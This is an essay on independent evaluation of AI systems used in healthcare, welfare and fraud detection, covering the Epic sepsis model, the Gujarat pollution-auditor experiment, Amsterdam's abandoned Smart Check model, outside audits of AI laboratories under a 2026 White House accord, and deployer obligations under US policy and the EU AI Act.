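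The clearest comparison comes from a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, sold the model to hundreds of hospitals. Such models are commonly measured by the chance that they score a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported 0.63 for patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. At the threshold used in that study, the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

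Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it, which is a version of the high-fidelity view. Tuning the threshold would change the number of alerts and misses but could not raise the 0.63, which does not depend on the threshold. Differences in patients or in how the researchers defined sepsis could explain part of the gap. The size of the usual gap can't be estimated from one model at one hospital system, but this result is reason enough for a buyer not to rely on the vendor's figure.

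A hospital can test a model on its own past patients before anyone acts on the scores. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), a guide for radiology departments, makes this the first step, before even a limited trial. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) reports from a 2023 survey that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models, and that 79% of those got models from the supplier of their health records software. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with more money and those that built their own models were more likely to have made these checks, so poorer hospitals depend most on what the supplier tells them.

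## What independent evaluation can correct

A hospital that tests a sepsis model on its own patients no longer has to trust the supplier's performance figure, but the testers may report to the manager who chose the model. An independent evaluation is done by people who gain nothing from the result and whom the deployer cannot choose, steer or silence. Even independent evaluators can do little about a bad purchase if they see only the flagged cases or start work after the deployer has renewed the contract.

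### A procedure that is hard to bend

At the invented agency that refuses every flagged claim, the $2 million detector flags 2,561 of 100,000 claims at a threshold of 2.0, 309 of them correctly. It misses 691 improper claims among the 97,439 it leaves unflagged.

Before signing the contract, the agency should write down the outcome that will count, the threshold and the result that would make it stop. A sensible outcome is the money correctly withheld, minus the cost of the software and reviewers, and minus the harm to people wrongly refused. The agency should then file the document with an outside body, such as the national audit office, so that the project team cannot pick the most flattering measure afterwards. The agency can still lower the threshold later if it has learned something about its claims, but it has to record the reason, and the evaluators should report the results before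 and after the change separately.

Once the system is running, outsiders draw one random sample of flagged claims and another of unflagged ones. They mix the files and remove the officials' decisions and the scores, because an assessor who saw a high score would probably look harder for a mistake. Two assessors judge each file separately, and a third settles any disagreement. They need to examine the unflagged files as thoroughly as the flagged ones. Otherwise the evaluation will repeat the error of the Dutch Benefits department, which kept checking the same groups and so kept finding mistakes in them.

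These samples measure how often the detector is right. To find out what it adds, the agency also needs claims that officials handle without it. The software could score every claim but hide the scores for a random tenth of them from the officials. If seeing some scores would change how officials treat the other claims, the agency could introduce the software office by office, in random order, and compare the offices that have it with those still waiting. Managers may object that it is wrong to hold back a useful system. That objection is serious for a sepsis alarm that has already worked elsewhere, but much weaker for a system that nobody has yet shown to work.

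The evaluators also have to look for wrong decisions that nobody appealed. In Medicare Advantage, the appeal figures for 2024 are compatible with anything from 9% to 98% of refusals being wrong. Suppose outside clinicians re-examined a random 400 of the refusals that patients never appealed and judged 30% of them wrong. With 88.5% of refusals unappealed, and 9.3% of all refusals already reversed, the overall share would be

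0.093 + (0.885 × 0.30) ≈ 36%

with a margin of about 4 points either way. Four hundred files would thus replace a range of 89 points with one of 8.

Finally, the contract should entitle the evaluators to publish by a fixed date, without the deployer's approval and with personal details removed. Otherwise the deployer can commission several evaluations and release only the one it likes.

### Sample sizes

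For a share p and a margin of error m, the number of cases needed for 95% confidence is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

The agency's precision is 12%. To estimate it to within 2 percentage points, the evaluators need

3.84 × 0.12 × 0.88 / 0.02² ≈ 1,000 flagged claims

If they only want to describe this year's 2,561 flags, and not how the detector performs in general, about 730 will do.

Misses are much harder to measure. Only 0.71% of the unflagged claims are improper, so a margin of 2 points would be useless. For a margin of 0.2 points, the evaluators need

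3.84 × 0.0071 × 0.9929 / 0.002² ≈ 6,800 unflagged claims

If each file takes two hours at $50 an hour, reviewing the flagged sample costs $100,000 and reviewing the unflagged one costs $680,000, a third of the price of the software. The assessors would find about 48 improper claims in the unflagged sample, and they would have to investigate more than 6,700 people who had done nothing wrong.

This helps explain why deployers rarely measure misses. Managers also have little incentive to do so, because measuring is expensive and finding many misses makes the system look worse. The detector overlooked 69% of the improper claims even though its miss rate was only 0.71%. Even with 6,800 files, the evaluators could only narrow the share it caught to between 26% and 38%.

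The evaluators can review fewer files by drawing more of them from just below the threshold, where misses are most common. In this example, claims scoring between 1 and 2 make up 14% of the unflagged claims but contain 55% of the misses. Sampling them more heavily would cut the total to about 5,400 files, which is still far more than most agencies would be willing to pay for.

### Auditors in Gujarat

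The best evidence on who should choose and pay an evaluator comes from audits of factory pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and reported to both the plant and the regulator.

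Under the scheme, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the regulator certified auditors every two years and could strike them off for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Auditors and plants said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

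The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different system for two years. It changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

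Near the end of the second year, engineers also repeated some of the readings at the plants that had kept the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. The auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

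Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest firms. The improvement was incomplete, since auditors still placed 39% of plants just under the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

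About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. For one common measure of organic matter in waste water, that is about 43 milligrams per litre, where the legal limit was 30. Part of the difference comes from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, whom the regulator punished most severely.

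The experiment tested all four changes together, so it cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the incentive had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise when it began. They also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, for example, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency even if their fees were higher.

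### What carries over to AI

An organisation that hires a consultancy to assess its own AI system is in much the same position as a Gujarat plant under the old rules. The consultancy wants repeat work and knows which result the client would prefer. Certification and a code of conduct did not prevent false reports in Gujarat. Deployers of similar systems could instead pay into a fund, and an audit office could assign evaluators and pay them from it. The price of an evaluation is also a clue to its quality. If judging 1,000 files properly costs $100,000, an evaluator who offers to do it for $20,000 is probably not planning to judge them properly.

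Repeat checks should also work for flags, since a second team can judge a fifth of the same files without knowing what the first team decided. But two teams are more likely to disagree about whether a claim is improper than two instruments are to give different dust readings. With no agreed correct answer, pay linked to agreement would reward assessors for guessing what their colleagues will say. Such pay would be even harder to use when assessors are judging whether an AI model is dangerous.

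Gujarat's regulator could also act on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once. Truthful reports gave plants a reason to clean up because penalties might follow. Many AI evaluations, however, go to the deployer but not to anyone with power over it. Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified evaluators. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but only a few organisations can assess the most advanced AI models.

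In the experiment, auditors arranged each visit in advance, so a plant could run its filters on the day of the visit. This weakness is likely to be worse with AI, where a deployer can prepare a clean set of cases for the evaluators. Evaluators should therefore draw the sample themselves from the full records.

### How Amsterdam stopped Smart Check

Amsterdam was unusually open about abandoning Smart Check in 2023. The AI system was meant to select welfare applications for the city to investigate. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, whose reporters obtained several versions of the model and the results of its pilot.

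The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 and estimated that it spent about €500,000 on the system, plus €35,000 on advice from the consultancy Deloitte. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year, which would repay the cost in under three months. The city also expected the system to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. The developers chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to these characteristics, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and Deloitte all approved the project. A council representing welfare recipients did not, arguing in March 2022 that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

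In the first test, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and it also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The developers changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases, and the gap between Dutch and other applicants closed. In internal tests, the reweighted model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

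In the pilot, which started in 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model while a caseworker reviewed the same ones. Smart Check was supposed to flag fewer people than the caseworkers, but it flagged more, and it was no better at finding the applications that deserved a closer look. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often, as the city's caseworkers had in an earlier test.

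The pilot was small for measuring bias. Suppose a model wrongly flags 7% of women and 5% of men. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, evaluators need about 2,200 women and 2,200 men who should not have been flagged, nearly three times as many people as in the whole pilot. Amsterdam may have found a much larger gap, but some of the shift in bias from one group to the other could have been chance. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the city could not "definitely" say that the system was not discriminating. He and others wanted perhaps another year to improve it, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, ended the project.

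Several things made this easier than it would have been for the Dutch tax authority. The city had decided beforehand to judge the system on two criteria, bias and whether it outperformed the caseworkers, and the system failed both. Because caseworkers reviewed every application in the pilot, the city could continue without the software the next day. Its own staff had built most of the system, so it was not bound by a long contract. The €2.4 million in savings was a projection, and the reporters describe no penalty for missing it.

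Politics mattered at least as much. After the childcare benefits scandal, continuing with a biased algorithm looked more embarrassing than admitting failure, because Groot Wassink expected other parties to attack him if he continued. He said they would have been right to do so.

The city tested its own system, so this was not strictly an independent evaluation. It still stopped the project, which is good evidence that a deployer can judge itself honestly when it has fixed the criteria and has little to gain from a favourable answer. The reporters' outside analysis showed that the model was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, which the city had never tested. The three bodies that approved the project in advance had not prevented these problems, because it took real applications to show that the model did not work.

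After the city dropped the model, its welfare office went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". An evaluation that compares a system with current practice can reveal problems in both, but the problems in current practice tend to get less attention once the system is gone.

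### Who audits the AI laboratories

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). They agreed to monitor their models, set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee review progress. The government announced no way of enforcing these commitments, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

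The companies later agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committee should also aim to meet by then. There is no deadline for an auditor to finish.

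Each company therefore chooses and hires its own auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system, and the findings go to a committee of its own board. The Accord is weaker than that system in one respect, because Gujarat's auditors had to send their reports to a regulator. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the Accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and independent checks on the auditors' work. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would benefit from demanding rules, but the Accord does leave these matters undefined. Even with disclosure, the company would still choose its auditor.

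Anthropic and OpenAI have each gone beyond the Accord in some ways. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, the non-profit that ran the trials of AI coding tools, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Under Anthropic's own standard for independence, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally, so a firm that earns much of its income from one laboratory should not audit that laboratory.

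Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that its only authority over Anthropic is what Anthropic grants and can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. These ties matter much less than the fact that Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. But METR's right to publish limits Anthropic's control, because if Anthropic ended the arrangement after an unfavourable report, people would know and the report would still exist.

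On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as a first phase and as a way of meeting its commitments under the Accord. An assessor with narrower access can answer the question it was given but may never discover a more worrying one.

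A third proposal would take some of the choice of evaluator away from individual companies. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had suggested modelling it on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. FINRA is funded by fees from the firms it oversees, but it can fine and expel them, and a government agency supervises it. A similar body for AI could assign evaluators and pay them from a common fund, as in Gujarat. Without a supervisor of its own, it might let the largest laboratories set the tests.

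It would also need evaluators whom both sides trust. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. These critics presumably fear that evaluators will exaggerate dangers, while Gyges fears that they will be too gentle. Random assignment and repeat checks would help with both problems because neither requires evaluators without opinions.

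Another difficulty is that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* An audit that takes six months may describe a model the company has already replaced. Assessors can partly avoid this by examining how a company decides to release a model, because those procedures change more slowly than the models. This is a form of process accountability, so a company with careful procedures could still release something harmful.

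None of these arrangements is mainly about whether AI is worth its price. An audit of safety controls will not help an investor judge what it means that Claude writes 90% of Anthropic's code. Safety and commercial value become connected when a finding would delay a product, because the company then has to weigh a newly discovered risk against revenue it has already promised.

### Where evaluation fails

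Decision makers can ignore an evaluator's advice or sign a contract before the findings arrive, as New York and Chicago did with gunshot detection. A stopping rule in the contract offers some protection against both, because it requires the deployer to explain publicly why it is continuing.

Small deployers may be unable to evaluate a system properly. A town with 2,000 claims a year and the same detector as the invented agency would receive only about 50 flags a year, enough to estimate precision only to within 9 percentage points. To measure misses as closely as the agency did, it would have to examine about 1,500 of its 1,950 unflagged claims. Towns that use the same product could pool their files, but the pooled estimate might not be exactly right for any of them, since precision depends on the local threshold and on how common fraud is.

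An evaluation can also examine the wrong thing. Even if outsiders had found that nH Predict estimated the average nursing home stay perfectly, a case manager allowed to deviate from its estimates by only 1% would still have been under pressure to send home patients who needed longer than average. The harm would come from the target, which an evaluation of the software alone would miss. Evaluators should therefore be able to see staff goals, quotas and contractors' payment terms, and to interview the people who work under these conditions without a manager present.

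### Appeals, records and contracts

Appeals are cheaper than evaluations, can help a person within weeks, and give evaluators evidence at no extra cost. But they correct only the decisions people challenge. After a successful appeal, a deployer could correct more errors by reopening every decision made for the same reason. If a claimant proves that a signature recorded as missing was there, the agency should look for other files in which the same scanner missed a signature.

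Public records requests can expose a system that its deployer would never have evaluated, as the lawsuit over the Medicare pilot did. Amsterdam handed over its model after such a request, which is unusual. Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* describes investigations of government systems in the Netherlands, France and Denmark, many of which took years of persistent research. This work often falls to journalists and campaigners because no regulator has the job. They choose the cases that look worst, which helps them find scandals but reveals little about how common those scandals are. They also tend to arrive after the harm, and they can't obtain records of a system's misses if the deployer kept none.

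A contract can do more because the buyer has the most bargaining power before signing. The buyer can demand a test on its own past cases, access for outside evaluators, and the right to leave without a penalty if the system misses an agreed result. Without that right, a cancellation fee can make it cheaper to keep a failing system, as it did for the benefits agency. However, only the buyer can exercise the right, and a manager who wants to keep the system may choose not to.

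### What the law requires of deployers

In April 2025, a memorandum from the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. This category includes systems that largely determine someone's access to a government benefit. Agencies had a year to comply and were supposed to stop using systems that did not. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements, and the required independent review can come from a colleague who did not help develop the system. A colleague may well spot a technical error but is badly placed to tell the head of the agency that an announced saving does not exist. The memorandum does not cover states, cities or private insurers using their own systems.

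The European Union's AI Act reaches further, since it also applies to companies and local authorities. It treats systems as high-risk if they decide who may receive or keep public benefits. Deployers must monitor how such a system works, keep its logs and assign trained people to oversee it. Public bodies must also assess the risks to fundamental rights before first using one, and notify a regulator of the result. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027.

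Under the Act, the deployer writes its own assessment of those risks, and for most high-risk systems the supplier certifies its own product. Neither has to let outsiders judge a random sample of cases or count the refusals that nobody appealed. A regulator can ask for documents and investigate, so it has the power that made truthful audits effective in Gujarat. It is less certain to receive truthful reports, because the organisations that write them also have to justify the system.
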